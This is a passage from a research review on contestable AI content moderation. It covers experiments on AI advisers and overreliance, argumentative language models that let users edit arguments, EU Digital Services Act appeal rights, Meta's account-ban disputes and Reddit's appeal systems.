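
A single dissent might make people more willing to disagree with the majority. Someone whose first answer matches the dissenter's can see that one adviser agrees, and has a written reason to keep that answer. Tsuchiya and Baba's results fit this account but don't test it, because they did not separate cases where the dissenter had good reasons for agreeing with the participant from cases where both made the same mistake.

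They think 3 to 2 votes failed because reconciling five opinions was confusing and took effort. Confidence did fall after these votes on income and reoffending, and one participant wrote that disagreement among the AIs was confusing. But people mostly kept their first answers after a 3 to 2 vote, right or wrong. This is a simpler explanation, since someone who ignores the advice will be no more accurate than before.

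### Earlier experiments with a dissenting opinion

Researchers tested the effect of adding one more opinion before they tested whole panels. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. Some people also saw another person's judgement. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, this second opinion reduced overreliance on the AI but made people reject more of its right answers, and accuracy did not change significantly.

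When the second opinions came from people who usually agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6.1. By those figures, a second opinion improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about two thirds of the time. Second opinions would therefore suit appeals better than routine decisions.

A second experiment, with 516 people, used the same second opinions but told some participants that another AI had written them, which made no significant difference. In both experiments, people relied less on the AI when the second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. Unlike in the car-price experiment, agreement did not make them rely on it more. This may be because everyone who saw second opinions saw some that disagreed, which could have lowered their trust in the AI generally.

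Each of the 20 reviews had 280 to 300 words, yet the median time for the whole first experiment was 176 seconds. At that speed, most participants must have skimmed the reviews and relied heavily on the labels beside them. The results may therefore apply more to hurried reviewers than to those who read the post.

In the third experiment, 336 people worked either without second opinions or with a button to request them. Among those who could ask a peer who usually agreed with the AI, 31 used the button at least once. They accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for people matched on age, education and similar traits who had no button, and they did not reject significantly more of its right answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that people ask slightly more often when the AI is wrong. These results are encouraging for content moderators, whom they mention as possible users. However,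 people who choose to ask may differ from those who don't in ways that the matching can't account for.

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested a second opinion that came with an explanation. In the study, 178 people tried to tell real hotel reviews from fakes, with help from a model that was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews. One group saw the model's prediction with the words that supported it highlighted. Another group also saw a second model's opposite prediction, with its supporting words highlighted. This group accepted significantly fewer of the first model's wrong predictions, but its overall accuracy was not significantly different.

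Another group saw the words for and against the prediction, all from the first model. They accepted more wrong predictions than people who saw a second model disagree. Seeing that another model had reached the opposite conclusion therefore seems to have helped people reject wrong predictions, beyond the effect of seeing evidence on the other side.

The second model's dissent did not make people better at spotting fake reviews. People with no AI help were right 61% of the time, and no form of help changed that significantly. Those who saw both models agreed with the first one about as often as people who had never seen its predictions, so the dissent in effect cancelled the first model's influence. This did no harm here because the first model was right only 60% of the time. If the first model were more accurate, cancelling its influence would lead to more mistakes.

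### What carries over to a flagged post

The models on a platform's panel are likely to be less independent of one another than the trees in Tsuchiya and Baba's study. Those trees were deliberately chosen to make different mistakes, whereas models that judge content often share their errors. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), for example, three language models that diagnosed students' mistakes in maths tutoring agreed with one another more than with the human consensus. If people give a moderation panel's unanimous vote as much weight as the study's participants gave the trees' votes, they will trust it too much.

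The format of the votes also matters. In the panel experiments, each vote came with a written reason, and participants had to show that they had read it before they saw the next vote. A notice showing only "5 to 0" takes a second to read. It might be less persuasive because people don't have to read five arguments in a row, or more persuasive because they see no weak reasons. An experiment could test this by showing some people only the count, some only the reasons, and some both.

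The participants also had little basis for rejecting the advice, because they were working in Japanese and judging American incomes from three decades ago with only seven facts about each person. A dissenting note saying that the author of the bus post is quoting someone else is much easier to check, so a good dissent may help more in moderation than it did in these experiments.

A unanimous vote gives reviewers no dissent to check, so a platform should be careful about showing one. Asking reviewers to record their own view first may not protect them. Participants in the income task did that and still gave up most of their right answers when all three advisers disagreed with them. It would be safer to show any dissenting reason but hold back the count until after the decision. Showing the count only when the panel is split, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests for its partial verdicts,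 would work only for a while, because reviewers would soon learn that no count means a unanimous vote.

Tsuchiya and Baba warn that because AI advisers are easy to copy, someone could create an artificial majority to steer people. A platform could create such a majority unintentionally by replacing one check with five copies of the same model.

Nobody in these experiments judged a decision about themselves. Seeing five votes is unlikely to convince the bus post's author that the flag is right, but it could make them think an appeal is hopeless. The experiments measured whether people changed their answers, not whether they gave up challenging a decision they still thought was wrong. If a platform doesn't show the vote to the person who hears the appeal, it should say so in the notice, so the author knows the five checks won't count against them again.

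## Systems in which a user's objection changes the verdict

An argumentative language model, or ArgLLM, calculates its verdict from written arguments that a user can edit. If the user adds a fact or lowers the score of a bad argument, the system recalculates the verdict, and anyone can trace how the edit affected it. The edit may still be too weak to change the verdict, and a false statement affects the calculation in the same way as a true one. The papers on these systems include accuracy tests, proofs and demonstrations, but no experiment in which users tried to correct a wrong verdict.

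### How arguments become a verdict

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, describe a system that checks claims in three steps. First, a language model writes an argument for the claim and one against it, and can add further arguments for and against each of those. The model then gives every argument a starting strength between 0 and 1. Finally, a fixed formula calculates the claim's strength, and the system treats the claim as true if the result is above 0.5.

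The formula is called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It begins with the arguments that have nothing supporting or attacking them, which keep their starting strengths. For any other argument, it combines the strengths of the supporters into one number, s, and those of the attackers into another, a, in the same way:

s or a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the individual strengths, and the result is 0 if there are none. The formula then moves the argument's starting strength, v₀, up or down:

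final strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a), if s is at least as large as a

final strength = v₀ − v₀(a − s), if a is larger

Suppose a journalist posts the text of an abusive message, and the system assesses the claim "this post is harassment". The claim starts at 0.5. The supporting argument, that the post contains a degrading insult, has a strength of 0.8. The opposing argument, that the journalist is quoting the message to condemn it, has a strength of only 0.4 because nothing in the post shows where the words came from.

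Claim = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70

The platform removes the post. The journalist then adds a screenshot of the original message, which supports the argument about quotation with a strength of 0.9.

Argument about quotation = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94

Claim = 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.94 − 0.8) = 0.43

The claim's score is now below 0.5, so the post goes back up. These arguments and numbers produced the verdict, whereas an ordinary rationale may have had no effect on the decision. But they explain only the last step. The journalist can see how 0.8 and 0.4 led to 0.7, but not why the model assigned 0.8.

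### Ways to intervene

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public website that lets people make such edits. Users can move a slider to change an argument's starting strength, or add a supporter or attacker to any argument. They can also type an objection into a chat for the app to turn into an argument, or upload a trusted document for the model to draw on. To avoid overloading users, the app allows at most four supporters and four attackers per argument and stops at two levels, but the largest setting would still produce 72 arguments about one claim.

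Freedman and colleagues give an example in which changing a single number corrects a verdict. Their system had wrongly judged a claim false because of an argument against it with a strength of 0.9. That argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its strength to 0.5 changed the verdict to true.

They also prove that under DF-QuAD, strengthening or adding an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim, and strengthening or adding one on the other side never strengthens it. *OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a guarantee that an edit always moves the verdict the way the user intends, which slightly overstates the result. If one supporting argument has a strength of 1, then s is 1 regardless of the other supporting arguments' strengths, so weakening one of those has no effect. Freedman and colleagues note that a different formula, quadratic energy, meets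 a stricter version of the guarantee. Even so, an edit can weaken the claim without reversing the verdict, as when the claim drops from 0.70 to 0.55 and the post stays down.

The guarantee also depends on the system interpreting the objection correctly. If the journalist writes that the insult is in quotation marks, a model could record this as further evidence that the post contains an insult, which would strengthen the claim. OmouAI, a tool for debating public policy with simulated stakeholders, has a sensible precaution against this. It restates the user's message as a single argument and proposes what that argument supports or attacks. The user then confirms or corrects the link before it counts.

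A user with many arguments to choose from may not know which to challenge. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, work backwards from the verdict the user wants. They give each link between arguments a weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies the strength passed along it. Their algorithm changes one weight at a time by a tiny amount, ε, and measures the effect on the claim:

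influence of a link = (new strength of the claim − old strength) / ε

It then adjusts all the weights in proportion to their influence and repeats this until the claim is within 0.01 of the target. In the journalist's case, before the screenshot, the link from the insult has an influence of 0.4 and the link from the quotation has an influence of −0.2. The insult is therefore the better one to contest, and halving its weight would bring the claim down to exactly 0.5.

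The algorithm reached its target in every randomly generated network that Yin and colleagues built to resemble recommendation systems. However, the targets were always reachable, because the researchers set each one halfway between the highest and lowest strengths that any choice of weights could produce. Their running example is a film rating, where a user who cares little about acting is entitled to give it less weight. A user whose post broke a rule has no such right to discount the rule, and the algorithm has no way to check whether a change that reaches the target is justified.

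### What the arguments do to accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested seven small or inexpensive models on three sets of 500 claims, and a larger model, GPT-4o, on the medical set. These are the results for the two most recent OpenAI models, with one argument on each side.

| Model and claims | Asked directly | Reasoning first | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, model sets the claim's start |
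|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, multi-step questions | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical questions | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medical questions | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to the usual methods. This is fair only when the model first gives the claim its own numerical score. When the claim started at 0.5 and the arguments alone decided the verdict, accuracy was 4 to 12 points lower than when the researchers asked the model directly.

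The gap remains with a newer model. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of real debates. The model got 74.4% right when asked directly. An ArgLLM built on it, with a neutral start, got 65.7% with one level of arguments and 64.6% with two. The debates most similar to moderation were Wikipedia discussions about whether to delete a page. On those, the ArgLLM's best score was 87.4%, compared with 97.4% for the model alone.

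Han and colleagues then redesigned the method for debates. Their version writes arguments from each speaker's viewpoint, scores an argument separately from its link to the claim, and takes the claim's starting strength from a second model that specialises in probabilities. It scored 78.4%, but the second model scored 77.0% by itself. When the claim's starting strength was neutral instead, the redesign scored 74.7%, about the same as asking DeepSeek directly. Where the second model was at least 80% confident, adding the arguments corrected 25 of its errors but introduced 33.

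One result does favour the formula. When Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the same arguments, scores and starting strength and asked it to decide, it was right 75.1% of the time, about three percentage points less than the formula. So a fixed formula can make the final decision without reducing accuracy, provided that its inputs are good.

### Correcting one case or correcting the system

An edit in ArgLLM-App changes the verdict on only one claim. If the bus post's author gets a flag reversed this way, the system will build new arguments for the next post that quotes an insult, and it may make the same mistake. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, argue that AI should be able to revise how it makes decisions after a successful objection.

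*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system in which a user's objection can change the verdict. ArgEval reads policy documents in advance and writes a shared set of arguments for each possible decision, with a condition stating when each argument applies. For a new case, a language model extracts the relevant facts, and the system drops the arguments whose conditions the case doesn't meet. DF-QuAD then scores the remaining arguments. Later cases use the same set of arguments, so an edit to one argument carries over to them.

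Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for an aggressive brain tumour, using clinical guidelines as the policy. They wrote 360 patient descriptions, and an oncologist helped set the rules for which of nine treatments suited each patient. In one case, ArgEval ranked surgery and an overly long course of radiotherapy above a suitable drug. The researchers adjusted the strengths of the arguments about radiotherapy. They also reworded two definitions, because the system had not treated the tumour's location, the thalamus, as ruling out surgery.

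These corrections to a single case raised the share of recommendations that matched the oncologist's rules from 80.1% to 87.8% across all patients. ArgEval then only matched the accuracy of the same model asked directly, but it generated about a tenth as much text. The test also made shared corrections easier. A third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so one fix could help many of them, whereas posts vary far more. The researchers who made the edits also knew the right answers. Before any correction, the 16 versions of ArgEval they tried matched between 44% and 88% of the recommendations, so a poor set of shared arguments can also cause errors across many cases.

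For rule H2, the shared arguments might include one for removing a post, because it compares a protected group to animals, and one for keeping it, because the author quotes the comparison to condemn it. If the second argument is too weak, an operator can strengthen it once for all future posts. If the system did not extract the fact that the man on the bus was speaking, stronger arguments won't help, and the operator has to fix how the system extracts facts, as in the thalamus example.

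### Who sets the strengths

Small changes to the journalist's case can reverse the result, as these variations calculated with DF-QuAD show.

| Variation | Claim after the objection | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot has a strength of 0.9, as before | 0.43 | Restored |
| Screenshot has a strength of 0.6 | 0.52 | Stays down |
| Model makes its argument about the insult twice, at 0.8 each time | 0.51 | Stays down |
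| Claim starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 0.77 | Stays down |
| Instead of the screenshot, journalist adds three vague statements at 0.5 each | 0.44 | Restored |

The fourth row shows a drawback of the more accurate design. If the model starts out 90% sure that the post is harassment, even perfect proof of the quotation lowers the claim's score only to 0.72. To win the appeal, the journalist would also have to weaken the argument about the insult, even though that argument is true. The appeal fails because of the model's initial estimate, which no written argument explains.

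Freedman and colleagues reply that people would disagree widely about an argument's strength too, so it is better to judge the model's scores by whether they lead to correct verdicts. By that test, simply asking the model for a score seems to be the best available method. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with three more complicated ones in 36 set-ups. Asking directly came first in 25 and was never significantly worse than the best method. The models were small and each set-up ran only once.

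The proponents also reply that users can see the scores and change them. That helps only if someone has the authority to decide the new score. OmouAI sets the strength of a user's argument from how confident the user says they are. This suits a policy discussion, but someone trying to get a post restored has a strong incentive to claim the highest confidence.

### Which edits count

The formula can't verify whether the screenshot is real. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking every argument to the text it came from, so that an auditor can find unsupported claims. This works well for statements about the wording of a post or a rule, but helps little with statements about what happened on a bus, because the post's author may be the only source. A platform could choose to believe authors unless the post contradicts them, but it would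 then accept some false accounts to avoid rejecting true ones.

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for controlling edits, though it concerns the labelling of industrial data. A named reviewer accepts, rejects, changes or adds arguments, and the system records each action with a reason and keeps the rejected arguments. A corrected decision becomes a precedent for later cases only after a separate check. If a reviewer later withdraws the precedent, the system flags the decisions that relied on it. For moderation, this suggests letting a post's author supply facts about that post, but letting only accountable staff change the shared arguments.

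Akhtar and Freeman have not built the check on precedents or measured whether the process improves decisions. (Akhtar works for MongoDB, whose database the demonstration uses.) They acknowledge that a model's scores can vary between runs, and that a record can count twice when two arguments draw on it, as in the third row of the table. They suggest having a separate model score the arguments and testing written scoring rules against independent judgements. They accept that requiring a reviewer for every correction could cause delays.

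It is not known whether ordinary users could do any of this. Freedman and colleagues planned tests with people, and Dejl and colleagues leave user studies of ArgEval to future work. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* lists what such tests should measure, including whether people can easily find and correct mistakes and whether checking the arguments takes longer than deciding without the system. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, arguments for and against helped people choose the right law but not write better reasons, which gives some grounds for doubt. A platform could spare authors most of the work by asking them one question, such as who said the words, and showing them how it had recorded the answer before recalculating the verdict.

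## Appeals against automated moderation in practice

People who appeal against a platform's decision can seldom edit the arguments behind it. They fill in a form and receive an answer from a person, a model or both. EU law entitles them to a reason and a review that isn't fully automated. Platforms have reversed about 30% of the decisions that users contested, but that rate doesn't show how often classifiers are wrong or whether explanations helped anyone to win. On Facebook and Instagram, people in the EU apparently couldn't write down why they disagreed.

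### What EU law requires

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires any service that hosts users' content to give a user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts their post or account for being illegal or against its rules. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), the statement must describe the restriction, the facts the service relied on, and any use of automated means. It must also name the law or rule, give the reasons the content falls under it, and explain how the user can seek redress.

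For the bus post, "unsafe under rule H2" would therefore not be enough. The platform would also have to explain why H2 applies, which would put its mistake on record so the author could answer it. A guard model's rationale would be easy to supply but might not meet this requirement, because the article requires the facts the platform relied on, and Na's experiments suggest that a rationale may have little to do with what led to the verdict.

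Article 20 requires services that spread users' content to the public to run a free internal complaints system and keep it open for at least six months after each decision, though the smallest companies are exempt. People can complain about a removal, a suspension, or a refusal to act on something they reported. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. The article sets no minimum for what those staff must do, so a reviewer who glances at a model's recommendation and confirms it might satisfy the wording. The experiments on overreliance suggest that such a check would miss many errors.

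Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute over a moderation decision to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The platform has to take part in good faith but doesn't have to obey the ruling, so someone who wants an enforceable decision still has to go to court.

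Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but it does little for those whose posts a platform removes. As Brandes notes, the explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main basis for the decision. The right applies only to decisions based on certain high-risk systems that the Act lists, in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and the list does not include ordinary moderation of posts. The decision must also have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies Article 86 from 2 August 2026, but the right depends on the rules that define high-risk systems. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those rules, so people may have to wait longer before they can use the right.

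### What platforms give as reasons

Platforms also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. They found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness across all eight. They also describe earlier research which found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but did not describe the corresponding actions as fully automated in the database. If platforms can't say consistently whether a machine made a decision, users can't rely much on that part of the statement.

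Brandes read 25 of these statements, one from each of 25 platforms, to see whether they explained the decision. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. The sample is tiny, and a language model graded the statements, with Brandes checking its grades but no second human coder. The users may also have received fuller notices than the database shows. Even so, most of these entries are closer to the cited-rule format than to a rationale, because they leave out why the rule applies, which the bus post's author would need to know to contest the decision.

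Brandes also describes a principle of American administrative law that would help people who appeal. Courts judge a public agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, which the agency can later expand on but can't replace. Under a similar rule, a platform whose first rationale for removing the bus post had failed couldn't simply have its guard model write another. If the platform found a second violation while reviewing the appeal, it could issue a new decision with its own reasons and right of appeal. The Digital Services Act has no explicit rule of this kind.

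### What a reversal rate can show

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaints systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms and conditions, as the removal of the bus post under H2 would.

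Outside bodies hear far fewer cases but overturn a larger share of them. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Jahangir's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* reports that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three quarters of the 1,500 decisions it had ruled on. It ruled for some users because the platform hadn't supplied the content, so not every reversal was a finding that the platform was wrong. The centre has since grown quickly. Courthouse News reports that it received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, of which over 12,000 were eligible. In more than 1,400 of its cases, users objected that a platform had left up reported hate speech.

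| Reviewer | Cases | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, over two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Outside bodies, first half of 2025 | over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, early rulings | 1,500 | over 75% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, hate speech left up | over 1,400 | 70% |

None of these percentages is a classifier's error rate, because people choose which decisions to contest. In a hypothetical example, a classifier removes 100,000 posts, of which 5,000 were acceptable, and the reviewers who handle appeals never make a mistake. At first, 20% of the people with acceptable posts appeal, and so do 2% of the people whose posts broke a rule. The platform then adds explanations, which might change who appeals in either of two ways.

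| | Appeals about acceptable posts | Appeals about posts that broke a rule | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 1,000 | 1,900 | 34% |
| Explanations persuade half of the rule-breakers not to appeal | 1,000 | 950 | 51% |
| Explanations make everyone twice as likely to appeal | 2,000 | 3,800 | 34% |

The classifier is wrong 5% of the time in every row. In the second row, the reversal rate jumps although the platform restores no more posts. In the third, explanations double the number of posts restored, correcting another thousand mistakes, but the rate stays the same. Judging the explanations by reversal rate would therefore favour the version in the second row over the more helpful one in the third.

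An explanation could also do harm without changing the rate. If a confident rationale discouraged equal proportions of people with acceptable posts and people who had broken the rules from appealing, the rate would again stay at 34%, but fewer posts would be restored. To detect this, a platform could give explanations to a random half of users, then have careful reviewers check a sample of all removals in each half, including those that nobody contested. The important measure is the share of wrong removals that are reversed.

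Most decisions probably go uncontested. At the pace Trujillo and colleagues recorded, the eight platforms they studied would issue about 2.5 billion statements of reasons in two years, and the 165 million contested decisions are less than 7% of that. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and platforms. People who didn't appeal may have agreed with the decision, missed the notice, or thought an appeal was hopeless.

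Reversals do set a minimum on the number of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, write the minimum as

F ≥ (1 − ε)R

where F is the number of wrongful removals, R is the number the platform reversed on appeal, and ε is the share of reversals that don't really concede a mistake. A platform might restore a post as a goodwill gesture, for example, or because the user supplied new evidence. "Wrongful" here means contrary to the platform's own rules, as it applies them. The minimum holds no matter who chooses to appeal, because people who stay silent can only add to the true number of mistakes.

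The minimum is useful when a platform has promised a certain accuracy. In the paper's illustration, a platform declares that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them (4.7%). It has missed its target unless it made more than 36.2% of those reversals without conceding a mistake. But the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to declare such a target in advance, so outsiders often have no target to compare the reversals with. A low number of reversals also doesn't show that a platform is accurate, since it can get one by making appeals difficult.

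The same reasoning gives a rough scale for the Commission's figures. Thirty per cent of 165 million is 49.5 million reversals. If platforms made a fifth of those without conceding a mistake, at least about 39.6 million decisions would have been wrong in two years, including decisions by people as well as by classifiers.

### Meta's account bans

Losing an account is more serious than losing a post, and it can also cut the user off from the tools for appealing. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). It also extended an AI support assistant to Facebook and Instagram users worldwide. The assistant can report problem content, show users why Meta removed a post and tell them how to appeal. Meta wrote that people would keep "a key role" in its most critical decisions, and gave appeals against disabled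 accounts as an example.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, recounts cases that the *New York Times* had investigated. Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, taught English to nearly a million followers. In March, Meta notified her that it would delete her accounts for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her that she couldn't request another review. The category alone gave her little to answer because it didn't identify which post, payment or message looked fraudulent.

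Meta told Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth in New York, that her accounts had contained child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over her accounts. If Meta had told her which upload broke the rules and when it appeared, she might have discovered the hack, and a reviewer might have had a reason to check who had been logged in. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but she got the accounts back only after a newspaper intervened.

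CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reports on a Toronto woman who lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts in September. She could reach only Meta's chatbots, which couldn't resolve the problem. By July, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. These reports show that some people could not find a way to reach a person, but not how common that was, because newspapers tend to hear from people whose appeals failed.

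A Meta spokesman replied that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. Both points may be true, but they don't answer the complaint about appeals. Even a more accurate classifier will produce many wrongful bans when it judges billions of items, and each of those users needs a review that can detect the mistake. The 13% figure covers only the first decision, so it doesn't show how many wrongful bans Meta corrects afterwards.

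### What the Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation, took its first case about a permanent account ban in 2026. The Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to disable the account. Meta had chosen the case, and its staff had examined the posts before the ban, so the ruling doesn't show how Meta treats people its software bans by mistake.

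The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or believed the stated reason was wrong. Many wrote that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child exploitation material. Others said they received no explanation, found no way to appeal, or had an appeal rejected within moments. The Board treats these reports as anecdotal. Its current rules don't allow it to hear these users' appeals.

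Even the published rules were hard to follow, because one Meta page stated that an account could lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, while another put the threshold at ten. The Board suggests that AI assistants might explain the rules better, provided that their answers match the policies. But without the record of a particular ban, an assistant can only guess at the reason for it, much as LR-Guard reconstructs its arguments after the verdict.

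The Board proposes that users be able to give written reasons when they appeal, and still be able to see Meta's justification after losing the account. It also suggests offering labels that match a policy's exceptions, such as "it's satire". A label for quoting an insult to condemn it would let the bus post's author raise H2's exemption with one tap, and people who didn't know about the exemption would learn of it. Some people would choose the label dishonestly, so a reviewer would still have to read the post.

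The Board also argues that an appeal is not effective if the platform runs the same decision through the same automated process with the same inputs, as it would by sending the bus post back to the classifier that flagged it. The Board would allow AI in appeals if it takes account of what the user has written. It would prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially when one violation is enough for a permanent ban. An AI reviewer has to be able to reverse a decision but also be hard to fool, since appeals that offer no evidence can sway it.

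The journalist whom the account threatened also had trouble getting a review. Meta didn't act on the bullseye posts until she complained to employees she knew. She was reporting harm that moderation had missed, while Rodney was contesting a wrongful ban, but both succeeded only by going around the official process.

MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes Meta welcoming the decision and noting that the Board had upheld the ban. Meta promised an update after reviewing the Board's recommendations. But the Board deliberately offered only guiding principles because the case was a pilot, so Meta has no specific demand that it must accept or reject. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases.

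### A text box and three files

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). RTÉ reported that the appeal forms did not appear to let people explain their appeal or provide supporting evidence. Meta denied breaking the law.

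If the Commission was right, the bus post's author could have received a perfect explanation of Facebook's decision and spotted the mistake in it, but had nowhere to write "I was quoting him". The reviewer would have seen only the post that the classifier saw. This is another reason not to treat the 30% reversal rate as proof that explanations helped people argue their case. On two of the largest platforms it covers, people apparently couldn't argue at all, so any reversals there must have come from reviewing the same post again.

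Meta's commitments, which the European Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026, also cover appeals. People who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will be able to give their reasons in a text box and attach up to three files as evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta has until the end of March 2027 to make these changes.

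Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, questions whether a text box and an attachment will be enough for people who have been wrongly banned. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship, told her that the organisation had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Account holders said their attempts to get redress under the Act had largely failed. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the files and how much of that work it will automate. She also wants the Commission to press for deadlines to lift unlawful bans.

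The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. It can open new proceedings, but it has none under way on Meta's moderation or complaint routes. The first useful evidence may come from the appeals themselves. After the text box appears, Meta could compare how often reviewers reverse decisions when people appealing do and don't write an explanation. But people who write one may have stronger cases to begin with, so a better test would have a second group of reviewers judge the same appeals without seeing the explanations.

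### Warnings to chatbot users

Chatbot companies have tended to tell users less about a flagged prompt than Article 17 requires for a restricted post. In 2024, some people who asked OpenAI's o1 model about its hidden reasoning received a warning that their request might violate the company's usage policy, with an instruction to try a different prompt. The warning didn't identify a specific rule. In Woodruff and colleagues' terms, it offered users recourse, because they could reword the request, but no way to contest the flag.

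Advice to reword may be enough for one blocked prompt. A novelist who wants a scene with a telephone swindler can add some context and ask again within seconds, which is faster than any appeal. But the advice is less helpful if the company counts flags against the account, because the second attempt could then look like a determined effort to get around the rules. A useful warning would include the kind of harm the classifier flagged and whether the flag affects the user's account.

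OpenAI and Anthropic both let people appeal account suspensions through a form. Someone with years of conversations has to guess which one to defend unless they are given the prompts that led to the suspension, or at least the dates of those prompts and the rule at issue. The company could often identify the conversation without revealing what triggered the flag.

The Digital Services Act probably protects these users less than it protects people who post on social media. Article 20 applies to services that spread users' content to the public, which a chatbot doesn't do in a private conversation. The article's rule against deciding complaints solely by automated means may therefore not cover these users.

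### Explanations and appeals on Reddit

The best evidence about explanations and appeals on a working platform comes from Reddit and predates today's guard models. Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities with the help of simple bots. In 2019, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues published a survey of 907 users whose posts moderators had recently removed. Thirty-seven per cent didn't understand why their posts were removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

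In a second study that year, Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts to see what users did after a removal. Explanations were associated with lower odds that moderators would remove a user's later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for platforms that can't write each one by hand. But the study was observational, and moderators may have chosen to explain removals to users who seemed most willing to learn.

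These results concern compliance more than error, and neither study measured whether explanations helped people overturn mistakes. Suppose a bot wrongly tells the bus post's author that the community forbids repeating insults, and the author never quotes one again. Later removals would fall, and the explanation would count as a success in the study. The survey has a similar limit, because an explanation can make a wrong removal seem fair.

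Shubham Atreja and colleagues worked with Reddit moderators to build AppealMod, a system that required banned users to answer extra questions before a moderator would see their appeal. The researchers expected users who weren't serious to give up, and the rest to provide information that would help moderators decide. They tested the system in a four-month randomised experiment in a community with more than 29 million members, where the control group used an ordinary appeals process.

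Under AppealMod, moderators saw only 30% of the appeals that people began, and fewer than 10% of the abusive ones, but they granted roughly as many appeals as in the control group. The success rate among the appeals they saw must therefore have been about three times as high, although the number of people who got their accounts back hardly changed. This is close to the second row of the invented example, and it happened because the form changed who appealed.

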